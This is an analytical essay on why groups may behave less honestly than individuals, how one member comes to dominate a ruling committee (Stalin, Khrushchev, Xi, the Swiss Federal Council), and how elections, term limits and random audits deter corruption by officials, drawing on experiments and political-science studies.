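One reason to behave worse in company is that a person's own refusal may change nothing. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn €10 to agree to the killing of a mouse. About half decided alone about one mouse each. The others were in groups of eight, responsible for eight mice, and decided at the same time without talking. Anyone who agreed to the killing got the €10, and if even one member agreed, all eight mice died. (These were surplus laboratory mice, which the laboratory would otherwise have gassed. The participants learned this only afterwards.)

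When people were offered €10 to agree to the killing of mice, 46.0% agreed when deciding alone and 58.6% agreed in groups, where one person's agreement was enough. Someone might refuse alone but agree in a group because her refusal is less likely to save the mice. Suppose she would feel as bad about the deaths as about losing €20. If she decides alone, she should refuse the €10. But if she thinks there is only a one in four chance that nobody else in her group will agree, refusing prevents an average of €5 worth of harm and costs her €10, so she takes the money. People who thought their refusal was less likely to save the mice were in fact much more likely to agree.

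All the mice in all the groups died, mostly because of the rule. Even if members had behaved exactly as people did alone, a group of eight would have spared its mice less than 1% of the time. Only the rise from 46.0% to 58.6% comes from a change in conduct.

A harmful measure usually needs several votes to pass a committee. Under majority rule, a member who expects the measure to pass without her can still use the excuse that it would have happened anyway. When a measure needs everyone's consent, that excuse is false, since any member could stop it. In the experiment by Muehlheusser and colleagues, every lie needed everyone's consent, yet larger groups lied more. The researchers suggest that even when every member has a veto, members of a larger group share the guilt more widely, because each can tell herself that any of the others could have stopped the lie.

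### Changed norms and loyalty

Having a partner may also change what people consider acceptable. Economists study this with a game in which a sender gives information to a receiver and can earn more by misleading him. In *Partners in Crime* (2017), Behnk, Hao and Reuben found that two senders acting together treated the receiver worse than a single sender did, both when the harmful message was a lie and when it was honest.

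In a later paper on the same question, *Shifting normative beliefs*, Behnk, Hao and Reuben asked people what they thought senders should do and what they expected senders to do. Adding a second sender made harmful behaviour seem more acceptable to everyone, including the receivers it harmed, but did not change what people expected senders to do. In Munich, by contrast, discussion changed what people expected of others. So there may be two separate effects. Having a partner may lower the standard, and talking to partners may make people think that nobody keeps to it.

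If people who are harmed judge the harm more leniently when two people inflict it than when one does, the public may be slower to punish a corrupt committee than a corrupt ruler.

Loyalty is another possible cause. Refusing to lie is harder when it takes money from colleagues, and a lie that benefits them can feel kind. According to Muehlheusser and colleagues, an experiment by Conrads and others found that people lied more when they shared the proceeds with a partner than when they worked only for themselves. In the Munich experiment, though, members lied almost as much when their colleagues gained nothing from it, so loyalty may add to the shift towards lying but isn't necessary for it.

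Groups can also be hostile to outsiders without gaining anything. *Nastiness in Groups*, by Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, found that people were more willing to harm others financially, at a cost to themselves, when they decided in a group. An earlier version, *Antisocial Behavior in Groups*, reports an experiment with 2,309 people in Slovakia and Uganda. Participants in groups more often chose actions that left everyone poorer but improved their own group's position relative to others. Being in a group caused this, rather than deliberating with it. In the Munich result, discussion caused most of the damage, but this experiment shows that a committee that never discussed anything would not necessarily be safe.

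### When someone is visibly hurt

In the Munich experiment, lying took money only from the researchers, and few participants would have felt sorry for them. Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2022), in *Are groups always more dishonest than individuals?*, repeated the version in which group members were paid jointly, then ran one in which lying took money from a charity. Each participant could earn up to €10, and whatever they didn't earn went to a local charity whose members perform as clowns for children in hospital. In a further version, the charity also received an anonymous copy of what participants had seen, reported and written in the second round.

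| Who bore the loss | Lied for gain, alone | Lied for gain, in groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 40% | 67% |
| The charity | 37% | 43% |
| The charity, which also saw the decisions | 27% | 28% |

The dishonesty shift appeared again when only the researchers lost money, but there was no significant shift when the charity did. Groups that did cheat the charity took less from it than dishonest individuals did. They also sent fewer messages calling for a dishonest report. Castillo and colleagues think people were reluctant to be the one who proposed taking money from sick children. They also asked other participants to divide money between themselves and the charity, with no die and no chance to lie. Groups and individuals gave similar amounts, so the groups did not take less simply because they were more generous.

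With about 30 people or groups in each cell, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A rough calculation from the middle row puts the true effect of deciding in a group between 19 percentage points less lying and 31 points more. Combining both charity versions narrows this to between 14 points less and 20 points more, so an effect as large as the original 27 points is unlikely, but a substantial one is still possible. The people assigned to groups in the first charity version may also have been less inclined to lie from the start. In the opening round, when everyone worked alone, 36% of them lied, compared with 52% of those who stayed alone. Adjusting for this did not make the gap between groups and individuals statistically significant, but the initial difference weakens the evidence that deciding in a group had no effect.

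Falk and colleagues, who ran the mouse experiment, also ran a version with a charity, and its results point the other way. People chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to children with cancer. Under the same rule as before, with no discussion, group members were again more selfish than people who decided alone. When participants repeated the task, the groups became even more selfish, while people deciding alone did not. When members chose one after another and could see earlier choices, almost nobody picked the donation once someone had taken the money.

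So an obvious victim is not always enough to protect against the influence of a group. A member in the clown experiment could do wrong only by getting the others to go along, which generally meant suggesting it to them. In the cancer charity experiment, she could take the money silently and assume that others would too. If shame explains the different results, a committee should have to discuss its decisions even if it then votes by secret ballot, because a member who can vote for something without defending it has little reason to feel ashamed.

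### What it costs to refuse

In the jointly paid experiments, disagreement cost members money. Suppose the die shows a two, so that an honest report earns each member in Munich €4 and a lie earns each €10. If an honest member refuses to join colleagues who insist on lying, all three get nothing. Her colleagues take the same risk by insisting, since she might hold out. But giving in would cost each of them €6 but gain her €6. A member who would lie for enough money will therefore find it easier to give in than her colleagues will.

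Real committees often have a harmless default outcome when members disagree. If they can't agree to give a contract to their friends, the money stays in the treasury and the members keep their salaries. A member who blocks the deal denies her colleagues a gain but takes away nothing they already had. The equivalent in the laboratory would be a rule that the true number is reported whenever members disagree. One honest member could then ensure a true report, and everyone would still collect the €4.

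The size of the group may matter for the same reason. In the video experiment, holding out cost one other person their pay in a pair, and four people theirs in a group of five. That pressure, rather than shared guilt, might explain why larger groups lied more. Refusal was rare. Of the 385 groups that could gain by lying, 22 failed to agree, in every case because at least one member never entered a number. Twelve of the 22 had exactly one man or exactly one woman. Muehlheusser and colleagues suspect that the members who entered no number did so deliberately, but nobody knows whether they were objecting to a lie.

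The default outcome can't be the whole explanation, because most members of the separately paid groups in Munich lied even though they could be honest without reducing anyone else's pay. Their choices also give a rough idea of what a harmless default would have achieved. Suppose each member's report had been a vote for or against a joint lie, with the truth as the default. A majority would have voted to lie in 35 of the 39 groups. All three members would have done so in 30 groups (77%), compared with 61.5% of people who decided alone, a difference small enough to be chance. On these figures, giving each member a veto over lying and making the truth the default would have removed about half of the shift towards lying, but it would not have made three people safer than one.

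This estimate may be too pessimistic, because each member decided only for herself. Someone who can't stop her colleagues from lying may see no point in being the only honest one, but she would have a reason to hold firm if her vote could stop them. Likewise, in the charity experiment, neither the members nor the charity received anything if the members failed to agree, so a member who cared about the sick children could not help them by refusing. If the charity had been protected when members disagreed, groups might have been more honest than individuals.

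### From strangers in a chat to a committee in office

A committee member can also object outside the committee. She can resign and say why, or go to a newspaper or a prosecutor. Nobody in these experiments could do any of this. The Munich participants didn't know whom they were talking to, and the only outsiders were researchers who already knew about every lie and did nothing. The version that sent anonymous copies of the decisions to the charity came closest to exposure. Both groups and individuals lied less in that version, but the researchers found no strong difference from the version without copies. Real exposure attaches a name to a decision, so it should deter people more.

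Committee members' fear that a colleague will expose them protects the public only while at least one member has stayed out of the wrongdoing. Once every member has voted for an abuse or profited from it, each has a reason to keep the others' secrets.

The stakes were also tiny. Someone who would lie for €10 might not help steal a pension fund, and the results with the hospital clowns support this a little. But the people who agreed to kill mice knew they were causing a death, and they still behaved worse in groups. A powerful office would also offer much more than €10, and the Swiss leaders behaved worse when there was more to take.

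The victims of committees are usually taxpayers, customers or voters, who are harder to picture than a child in hospital. In *The plurality effect*, Diekmann, Huang and colleagues found across six experiments and three supplementary studies that people were more dishonest towards groups than towards individuals. Members of a committee that takes a little from each of several million people may therefore find it easier to ignore the harm, as the Munich groups did, than to feel ashamed of it.

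Unlike strangers who meet for a few minutes, colleagues who serve together for years have time to build a reputation for honesty that they don't want to lose, and a new member may learn from them that certain suggestions are unacceptable. They also have time to do one another favours. In experiments, Castillo and colleagues found that people who had been in a dishonest group were more likely to be dishonest afterwards when they were alone, so a member of a corrupt committee may take its standards with her to her next post.

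## How one member comes to dominate a committee

Most committees answer to someone who would object if three members locked out the other two. When a committee holds supreme power, no higher authority can prevent a majority from expelling a colleague or ignoring the rule that gives him a vote. Voting rules and vetoes then restrain abuse only as long as the members follow them. When they stop, the result is often personalist rule, in which one leader controls appointments and policy without effective constraint from colleagues.

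### Why three members may be safer than four

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models which ruling groups can last if members are free to expel one another. Each member has a fixed amount of strength, such as troops or followers, and any members who together hold more than half of the committee's total strength can permanently expel the rest. Members cannot make binding promises. They want above all to stay in, and after that to have as large a share of the power as possible. They look ahead, so no member helps to expel a colleague if she would then be expelled herself.

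Suppose the members are almost equally strong, but not exactly.

| Members | Stable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | There is nobody to expel. |
| 2 | No | One is slightly stronger, so she holds more than half of the strength and expels the other. |
| 3 | Yes | Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, who therefore refuses to join in. |
| 4 | No | Any three can expel the fourth, and because a group of three is stable, they need not fear one another afterwards. |
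| 5 | No | Any three can expel the other two and stop there. |
| 6 | No | Three members with slightly more than half of the strength can expel the other three. |
| 7 | Yes | Three members hold less than half, so a purge needs at least four. It would leave four, five or six people, and that group would soon shrink to three. The plotters who would go next refuse, and the others are too weak without them. |

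The next stable sizes are 15 and 31, each twice the previous size plus one. Mutual distrust protects the members of a stable committee, because nobody dares to start a purge that might not stop. This protection is fragile, because if one of seven members dies and nobody fills the seat, three of the remaining six can safely expel the others.

Making expulsion harder doesn't always help either. If expelling a member takes 60% of the strength instead of half, neither member of a pair can expel the other, so a group of two is stable. But that makes a committee of three unstable, because any two members can expel the third and then trust each other. With this rule, the stable sizes up to seven are one, two, four and seven.

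Differences in members' strength matter more than the size of the committee. Suppose three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Expelling someone takes more than 6, half the total, so no member can do it alone. If any two expelled the third, the stronger of them would then hold more than half the remaining strength and would expel the weaker. The weaker partner therefore has a reason to refuse, and all three stay.

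If the strongest member grows from 5 to 8, he holds more than half of the new total of 15 and can expel both colleagues, who have only 7 between them. The change is abrupt, because the balance would have held even at 7. His colleagues might want to stop him at 6, when they could still outvote him. But if the member with 3 helps the member with 4 to expel him, the member with 4 will then expel her. The same distrust that kept the committee together now keeps the two of them from acting against him.

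Being the strongest member can also be dangerous. If a member with a strength of 10 joins the original three, the others hold 12 of the total 22, so they can expel him. They have good reason to, because the three of them form a stable group, while any smaller group that included him would end with him ruling alone. A member who hopes to dominate should therefore look weaker than he is until he is stronger than all his colleagues combined.

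The model assumes that everybody is a power-seeker. Three people who are content with what they have will not plot, whatever their strengths. But with strengths of 3, 4 and 8, only the strongest member's wishes matter, so it is enough for that member to be a power-seeker. Members of a real committee also would not know each other's strength to the nearest unit, and it would be foolish to choose seven seats over six because of this arithmetic.

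Members can also concentrate power by changing the voting rule, without replacing anyone on the committee. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) examines which rules survive when people use the rule itself to vote on replacing it. Under one pessimistic assumption about how voters compare rules, with ties favouring the existing one, majority rule in a committee of five does not survive. The only rules that do are dictatorship, majority rule among three people, and near-dictatorships, in which any change needs the agreement of one particular person and at least one other person.

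### Why colleagues don't stop him in time

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin take each member's strength as given, so they don't explain how a member gets from 5 to 8 while his colleagues are watching. Svolik offers an answer in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. A dictator can use his position to take power from the people he rules with, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat is credible because coups have ended 35% of the authoritarian regimes that collapsed since 1945, more than any other cause, according to figures from Geddes, Wright and Frantz that the political scientist Paine cites.

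Colleagues can try to remove a leader by coup, but it may fail, and the plotters may die. Each small grab for power is also hard to tell from ordinary business, since a leader who replaces a police chief may want a loyal one or just a better one. Colleagues who aren't sure let it pass. That makes the leader stronger, so a coup is less likely to work and the next grab is safer for him. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while colleagues can still remove the leader, and established once they can't.

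A series of sensible decisions to wait can end badly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a colleague gains 10 by removing a leader who is bent on domination, gains nothing by removing one who isn't, and loses 10 if her coup fails.

| | How likely his colleagues think it is that he wants to dominate | Chance that a coup works | Expected gain from a coup | Expected gain if they knew he wanted to dominate |
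|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first grab | 30% | 70% | −0.9 | +4 |
| After the second | 50% | 55% | −1.75 | +1 |
| After the third | 90% | 30% | −4.3 | −4 |

Given what the colleagues believe about the member's intentions, a coup against him is never worth the risk. If they had known his intentions at the start, they would have acted, and he would probably not have tried to take more power. By his third grab for power, even being certain of his intentions would not help them.

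### What meetings and fixed terms can do

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that councils and parties help a dictator's allies check whether he is keeping his promise to share the benefits of governing. Without them, only the ruler knows how large the benefits are, so when he says that there is nothing to share this year, his allies can't tell whether he is lying. They have to threaten rebellion each time to deter him from cheating, which means that a real crisis can bring down an honest ruler. A council that meets regularly and reviews the accounts lets the allies see what there is to share. Its rules also help because everybody notices when the ruler breaks them, for example by cancelling a monthly meeting, whereas colleagues may disagree about why he replaced a police chief.

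All this works only while the allies could actually remove him. Suppose it takes a share κ of the total power to govern, and the ruler himself holds λ. He recruits just enough allies to supply the rest, κ − λ. Rebels can draw on the people he left out, who hold 1 − κ, so they need another 2κ − 1 from his allies. The fraction of the allies who must rebel is therefore

(2κ − 1) / (κ − λ)

If governing takes 60% of the power and the ruler holds 20%, half of his allies must turn on him to remove him. If he holds 35%, four fifths must. As he approaches 40%, he becomes safe unless practically all of them rebel. A ruler who holds 60% needs no allies, and AI might put someone in that position if they could use it in place of soldiers and officials.

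In this model, a challenger privately tells each ally what he would give her, and she joins the rebellion if the offer is high enough. The lowest offer she will accept is the fraction above multiplied by the sum of what the ruler pays her and the punishment for a failed rebellion. If the pay and the punishment are both 1, the challenger must offer 1 when the ruler holds 20% of the power and 1.6 when he holds 35%. So a ruler can keep his allies by paying them more or by making the punishment harsher.

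A larger council is not necessarily harder to dominate. If any of ten people could stand up to the leader, each would prefer that someone else do it, for much the same reason that people in groups of eight were more willing to let the mice die.

Fixed terms make it easier to see when a leader has gone too far, because everyone knows when a term ends. They also limit how many small power grabs he can make. Boix and Svolik's example is Mexico, which had more than 50 presidents in the four decades after independence in 1821, or about one every nine months. After the ruling party was founded in 1929, presidents handed over power peacefully every six years. Term limits kept any one president from making himself permanent, but they didn't stop the party from holding the presidency until 2000, often with the help of fraud.

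A strong enough leader can also abolish the limit. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a deal doesn't truly share power unless it leaves the ruler worse off for breaking it. Giving colleagues control of the agenda can do this, and so can an outside enforcer. But where institutions are weak, a ruler can disregard these arrangements too, so power-sharing depends on whether his rivals have force of their own.

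### Stalin and the power to appoint

In April 1922, the Soviet Communist Party made Joseph Stalin its general secretary, a post that looked mainly administrative. The Politburo, the committee that made the main political decisions, had seven full members. Vladimir Lenin's illness soon reduced it to six in practice, and three of them (Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev) combined against Leon Trotsky. The case doesn't closely match the model's arithmetic, because the members were far from equally strong and Trotsky kept his seat until 1926. But Trotsky does fit the example of the member with a strength of 10, since his colleagues feared him most and united against him.

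The general secretary's office assigned party officials to posts across the country. Local party secretaries had a large say in who went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which elected the Politburo and confirmed the general secretary. As general secretary, Stalin therefore helped choose the people who would judge between him and his colleagues.

1. In notes dictated in December 1922 and January 1923, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and advised the party to remove him as general secretary.
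2. In May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, senior party members heard the notes. Zinoviev and Kamenev, who still feared Trotsky more, spoke up for Stalin, and he kept the post.
3. By December 1925 they had changed their minds and attacked Stalin at the party congress. They lost by 559 votes to 65.
4. The Central Committee removed Zinoviev from the Politburo in July 1926 and Trotsky in October. The party expelled both men in November 1927.
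5. Stalin then turned on Nikolai Bukharin, his main ally against them. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929.

Stalin was in the majority every time. Each of his partners had some reason to think someone else was the greater danger when they joined him, but each helped remove a person whose support they later needed.

The appointments may explain less than this account suggests. The historian James Harris (2005), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, argues that Stalin's office had too many posts to fill them all with his personal followers. In Harris's view, regional secretaries backed Stalin largely because he protected them from challengers in their own regions. If so, Stalin's power came more from his ability to keep officials in their jobs than from choosing people who would be grateful. Still, dictators often put loyalists in posts that require competence. Egorov and Sonin (2026),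 in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, attribute this to dictators' need to survive threats to their rule.

Stalin was still constrained for a time after he beat his rivals. Boix and Svolik date the end of collective leadership to the purges of 1936 to 1938. After that, the Politburo's formal rules stayed essentially the same, so a committee still governed the Soviet Union on paper, but Stalin made the important decisions with four to eight people he chose. He set the agenda, place and time of their meetings, which were often late at night, and nobody kept a record.

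Boix and Svolik also point out that Stalin's associates regained some independence in running their parts of the government during the Second World War, and that he attacked them personally as soon as the war ended. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, they met without him about 40 times a year, set up subcommittees and followed regular agendas. These were the same people in the same country, so neither Russian history nor their own characters can explain why they behaved like a committee only when he wasn't there.

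### How Khrushchev's colleagues removed him

After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev became party leader. In June 1957, a majority of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to depose him, partly because they suspected he meant to get rid of several of them. Khrushchev insisted that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, had its members flown to Moscow. The members, many of whom owed their careers to Khrushchev, took his side. By March 1958, Khrushchev had dismissed Zhukov and become head of the government as well as the party.

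Khrushchev lasted only another six years, although Svolik's account suggests that he should now have been safe. His reforms had angered the officials who had saved him. In 1961 he introduced compulsory turnover in party posts, and in 1962 he split the regional party organisations in two. During 1964, Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, both of whom he had promoted, quietly sounded out members of the Central Committee about removing him. They had the support of the head of the KGB, the security police that was supposed to protect Khrushchev.

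On 12 October, while Khrushchev was on holiday by the Black Sea, Brezhnev telephoned and asked him to return. The Presidium confronted him the next day. On 14 October he agreed to step down and the Central Committee approved his departure. Brezhnev became head of the party and Alexei Kosygin became head of the government, and the Central Committee resolved that one person should not hold both posts again.

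The plotters had learned from the failed attempt of 1957, and this time they had the Central Committee on their side before they moved. They also had less to fear. Stalin would have killed the losers of 1957, but Khrushchev sent Vyacheslav Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Georgy Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan. In Boix and Svolik's terms, this lighter punishment for failure made it less risky to rebel against a leader, including Khrushchev himself.

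Patronage had not made Khrushchev secure, because people who owe their posts to a leader may still abandon him if he threatens those posts. His fall kept a committee in power, but officials under Brezhnev stayed in office for decades, and corruption flourished. A ruling group whose members promise to leave one another alone can be both very stable and very corrupt.

### China's return to one dominant leader

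Mao Zedong dominated China until he died in 1976, and his successors tried to prevent anyone from doing so again. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping criticised the concentration of power in one person, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The general secretary of the Communist Party, who matters more than the president, never had a written limit. From about 2002, senior leaders also followed an unwritten rule that nobody aged 68 or over should begin a new term. Under Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012, the Politburo Standing Committee had nine members with separate responsibilities and no one clearly in command.

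This system was never as collective as it looked. Deng was the most powerful man in China through the 1980s without being president or party leader, and he helped bring down two general secretaries. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part I* reports on a study of China's three leadership transitions after Mao, which found that an "old guard" of experienced figures with their own followers can restrain a new leader, but only if they trust one another and coordinate. When Xi Jinping became general secretary in November 2012, the old guard was ageing and divided.

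The Standing Committee shrank from nine members to seven at the same time. Xi took charge of the military at once, whereas Hu had waited two years. He also began a campaign against corruption. In 2015 a court gave a life sentence to Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Standing Committee, whose rank would once have protected him. Xi chaired new bodies that took over decisions on security and economic reform. The party named him its "core" in 2016, and a year later it chose a Standing Committee without an obvious successor.

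In March 2018, the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. This breach of the old arrangement was plain to see, but by then nobody was in a position to resist it. Xi began a third term as party leader in October 2022, aged 69, with a Standing Committee full of his allies. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, who were both only 67, left the committee.

Much of the corruption the campaign targeted was real. An official who has taken bribes can't easily object when investigators come for a colleague, and a leader who controls the investigators can choose whom they pursue first. When many members of a ruling group are corrupt, it is easier for one of them to seize power. Such a campaign may reduce theft and bribery, but it can also remove the last people able to restrain the leader, which may make the government more dangerous.

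### Why the Swiss council has lasted

The Federal Council, a committee of seven, has governed Switzerland since 1848. Parliament elects each member separately for four years. Each member runs a department, but the council decides important matters together. The presidency must pass to a different member every year and brings little extra power. No member has come to dominate the council as Stalin or Xi dominated their committees.

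Switzerland's Federal Council has seven members, which is one of the stable sizes in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, but the model doesn't apply because a majority of the councillors can't expel a colleague. Parliament elects the councillors and has declined to re-elect only four of them. One was Christoph Blocher, the forceful leader of the largest party, who joined the council in 2003 and kept campaigning much as he had before. In 2007, parliament gave his seat to Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, another member of his party. Blocher had come nowhere near seizing power, and his opponents had ordinary political reasons to want him out, but they were able to remove him without plotting or risking prison.

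The council as a group can still be tempted to hold on to power. In August 1939, parliament gave it sweeping emergency powers, and some of them remained in force years after the war. Voters took them back in 1949 by very narrowly passing a referendum that the government opposed. No councillor made himself a dictator during those ten years, but the council as a whole was slow to give up power.

Switzerland is weak evidence about committees that hold supreme power, because its council has never held it. Voters can overturn laws, the cantons run much of the country, and parliament chooses the commander of the army in wartime. Switzerland is evidence that a small group can share executive power for well over a century if outsiders control who sits on it and the chair rotates before anyone can use the position to gain much power.

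### What the comparative data add

Four cases are too few to show how often one person comes to dominate a committee. The most widely used data on the question come from Geddes, Wright and Frantz, and cover autocracies from the end of the Second World War to 2010. They score how personalist each autocracy was in each year, using signs such as whether the leader controls the security services and chooses the party's top committee. *The New Dictators* (2016), by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, uses this classification to report that personalist regimes rose from 23% of dictatorships in 1988 to about 40% in more recent years.

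Many communist parties lost power after 1989, which would have raised the personalist share even if no leader had taken power from his colleagues. The rise therefore doesn't mean that nearly a fifth of ruling committees turned into one-man regimes, but personalist rule is clearly common. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the same researchers, argues that leaders concentrate power more easily when the group that brought them to office was divided from the start, because a leader can bargain with its factions one at a time. Stalin used this method when he allied with successive partners.

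Chang and Golden (2010) found in *Sources of Corruption in Authoritarian Regimes* that personalist regimes were more corrupt than military or single-party ones. This is the most direct evidence that people who share power abuse it less than one person who holds it alone, even when all of them sought it. But international measures of corruption depend heavily on what experts and business people believe. A ruler whose family owns the national airline is easy to notice, while a party whose thousands of officials each take a little may look less corrupt than it is.

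*Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) compares how dictatorships behave abroad, separating leaders whose colleagues could punish them from personalist leaders, who had escaped such control, and civilian regimes from military ones. Personalist leaders started more international conflicts than civilian leaders who answered to a ruling party, and those civilian leaders were about as peaceful as democracies. Military juntas fell in between, so who sat on the committee seems to have mattered, as well as whether there was one. Most of these conflicts were threats or clashes short of war, and starting one isn't necessarily corrupt, but the pattern suggests that colleagues restrain a leader from taking large risks at other people's expense.

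All of these comparisons have trouble separating cause from effect. Countries with oil wealth or weak institutions may be prone to both one-man rule and corruption, whatever the number of rulers. War may allow a leader to push his colleagues aside, so conflict may lead to personalist rule as well as result from it. Aggressive and greedy people may be more likely to break free of their colleagues, in which case personalist regimes would be worse partly because of who runs them. Studying Stalin's absences from Moscow avoids some of these problems, but it shows how his colleagues organised their work, not whether they stole less.

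Nearly all the people on these ruling committees had also fought their way to power, so the data compare one power-seeker with several and provide almost no direct evidence about people who never wanted the job. Still, committees of power-seekers do better than one might fear. Meng and Paine observe in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels usually last a very long time. They attribute this to power-sharing between the leader and his commanders, to whom he had to delegate control during the war. Their years of dealing with one another make the bargain credible afterwards, and the commanders presumably have the skills to fight him if he breaks it.

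Committee members chosen by lot would probably be much less inclined to take over. But they would have no shared history, and no troops, party or region behind them. If one member did want more power and controlled the staff and appointments, the others might see exactly what she was doing but have only their votes to stop her.

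## Elections, audits and divided powers

Office holders who have nothing to fear from their colleagues may still behave well because they fear outsiders. Voters can refuse to re-elect them, auditors can look for missing money, and prosecutors can take them to court. If such threats account for most good conduct in office, the number of people who share power and whether they wanted it matter much less.

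### When abuse pays

An office holder who cares only about her own interests will abuse her power when

*G* > *p* × (*V* + *F*)

Here *G* is her gain from the abuse, and *p* is the chance that somebody discovers it and punishes her. *V* is the value she places on keeping her office, and *F* is how bad any other penalty, such as a fine or prison, would be for her. A conscience adds to the right-hand side even if nobody finds out. The leaders in the Swiss experiments faced no penalties, so little except conscience restrained them.

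Suppose a mayor could steal $50,000. Another term would be worth $150,000 to him, and a conviction would cost him $200,000 in fines, lost freedom and disgrace.

| Chance of punishment | Average loss if he can run again | Average loss in his last term |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $35,000 (he steals) | $20,000 (he steals) |
| 20% | $70,000 (he doesn't) | $40,000 (he steals) |
| 30% | $105,000 (he doesn't) | $60,000 (he doesn't) |

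A 14% chance of punishment is about enough to keep an elected official honest if he can run again, but in his last term it takes a 25% chance.

Elections discipline power-seekers best, which is a problem for the idea of giving power to people who never wanted it. Someone who would be glad to go home does not fear losing office, so she is in the same position as the mayor in his last term. A power-seeker who valued another term at $500,000 would behave himself if the chance of punishment were above about 7%.

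Theft is also easier to deter than a seizure of power. A thief still faces the same police and courts the next day. Someone who takes over the state gains far more, including control of the people who might have punished her, so *p* falls almost to zero once she succeeds. The field evidence on deterrence comes mostly from mayors and village officials, who answer to a national government they have no hope of taking over.

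### Mayors who can and cannot run again

In 1997 Brazil amended its constitution to let mayors run for a second consecutive term, and in 2003 the federal government began to audit towns picked by lottery. The auditors found some brazen schemes. The town of Itapetinga, for example, received $110,000 to buy school lunches. It advertised the contracts an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

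Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audits to compare 270 first-term mayors with 206 second-term mayors, who could not immediately run again. Corruption involved 7.4% of the audited money under second-term mayors and 5.5% under first-term mayors, which Ferraz and Finan report as 27% lower. After they adjusted for other differences between the mayors and between the towns, the gap was 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 for a town with average federal funding.

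Second-term mayors had also held power for longer, which might itself have made them more corrupt or taught them how to steal. To test this, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who had been mayor before, and found a gap of 3.8 points. They also compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won re-election with towns where he had barely lost. That gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the statistical method, though some of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

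Another test used violations that voters were unlikely to notice, such as storing medicine badly or spending health money on teachers. These were about equally common in both terms. Ferraz and Finan argue that if experience had made mayors worse, these violations should have increased too. But many of them were probably just careless, and experience may make a mayor more careful as well as greedier.

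Elections may only postpone some of the theft. In the model that Ferraz and Finan use, a corrupt mayor behaves well in his first term only if a second term is worth more to him than what he could steal now, and part of that worth is what he expects to steal later. Voters therefore learn little from his good conduct. Suppose half of all mayors are honest, and corrupt mayors behave well 80% of the time in their first term. Then only 56% of the mayors who behave well are honest. Voters are right to re-elect them, since only 50% of newcomers would be honest, but the other 44% are corrupt and expect to steal in their second term.

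In towns with a local radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors were about 5 points less corrupt than elsewhere, but first-term mayors were about 3 points more corrupt. Ferraz and Finan argue that a corrupt mayor gains nothing by pretending to be honest if voters will find him out anyway, so he takes what he can in his first term and loses the election, and the mayors who are re-elected are more honest. Only about 80 towns had no local media, so this result is less certain than the main one. In an earlier paper, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2006), Ferraz and Finan found that voters do respond to such information, as publishing audit results before an election significantly affected whether corrupt mayors won.

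### Term limits

Abolishing term limits might reduce the extra stealing by mayors in their last term, but it would also keep mayors in office longer, which creates a different problem. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci studied how Italian towns awarded contracts. Like Ferraz and Finan, they compared mayors who barely won another term with new mayors who had barely beaten the incumbent. They also used a March 1993 reform that limited mayors to two terms but gave those already in office the chance of one extra term.

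Longer tenure for mayors led to worse contracts. An earlier version of *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* reports that fewer firms bid, the work cost more, the winner was more likely to be local, and the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly. Favouring local firms known to do good work would not explain why towns paid more. Coviello and Gagliarducci think mayors and local bidders gradually learn to collude.

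The Brazilian and Italian results are compatible. Mayors have less to lose when they face no further election, but they also gain more friends to favour the longer they stay in office. Any term limit therefore trades one danger for the other. A one-term limit makes every term a last term. With a limit of four four-year terms, at most a quarter of terms are last terms, but a mayor may have up to sixteen years to get to know the contractors.

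Nobody has established which limit is best for preventing corruption. Ferraz and Finan's data can't show how a mayor would behave in a third term, because no mayor was allowed one. In a later paper on the Brazilian audits, Avis, Ferraz and Finan describe a study of American governors in which Sieg and Yoon estimated that term limits make voters about 6% worse off overall. That figure covers everything voters care about in a governor, not just honesty.

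Committee members chosen by lot for one short term have little time to build corrupt relationships, but the threat of losing re-election can't deter them, so they need some other deterrent. Athens made its magistrates submit their accounts for inspection at the end of the year and allowed citizens to bring charges against them.

### Random audits

By February 2015, Brazil's audit programme had reached 1,949 towns, some more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. A lottery chose which towns were audited, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The towns with an earlier audit had about 8% fewer acts of corruption. An audit also made a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor about 20% more likely, though both remained rare.

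Very little of the reduction in corruption came from voters replacing dishonest mayors. Mayors who stayed in office behaved better when they had more to fear. In towns where the auditors returned while the same mayor was still in office, corruption was 12.7% lower than in towns without an earlier audit. Using a statistical model of mayors and voters, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the overall reduction to fear of legal penalties, 28% to fear of losing votes, and less than 1% to the replacement of corrupt mayors. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, and few mayors in the data had won re-election after an audit, so replacement had little chance to matter.

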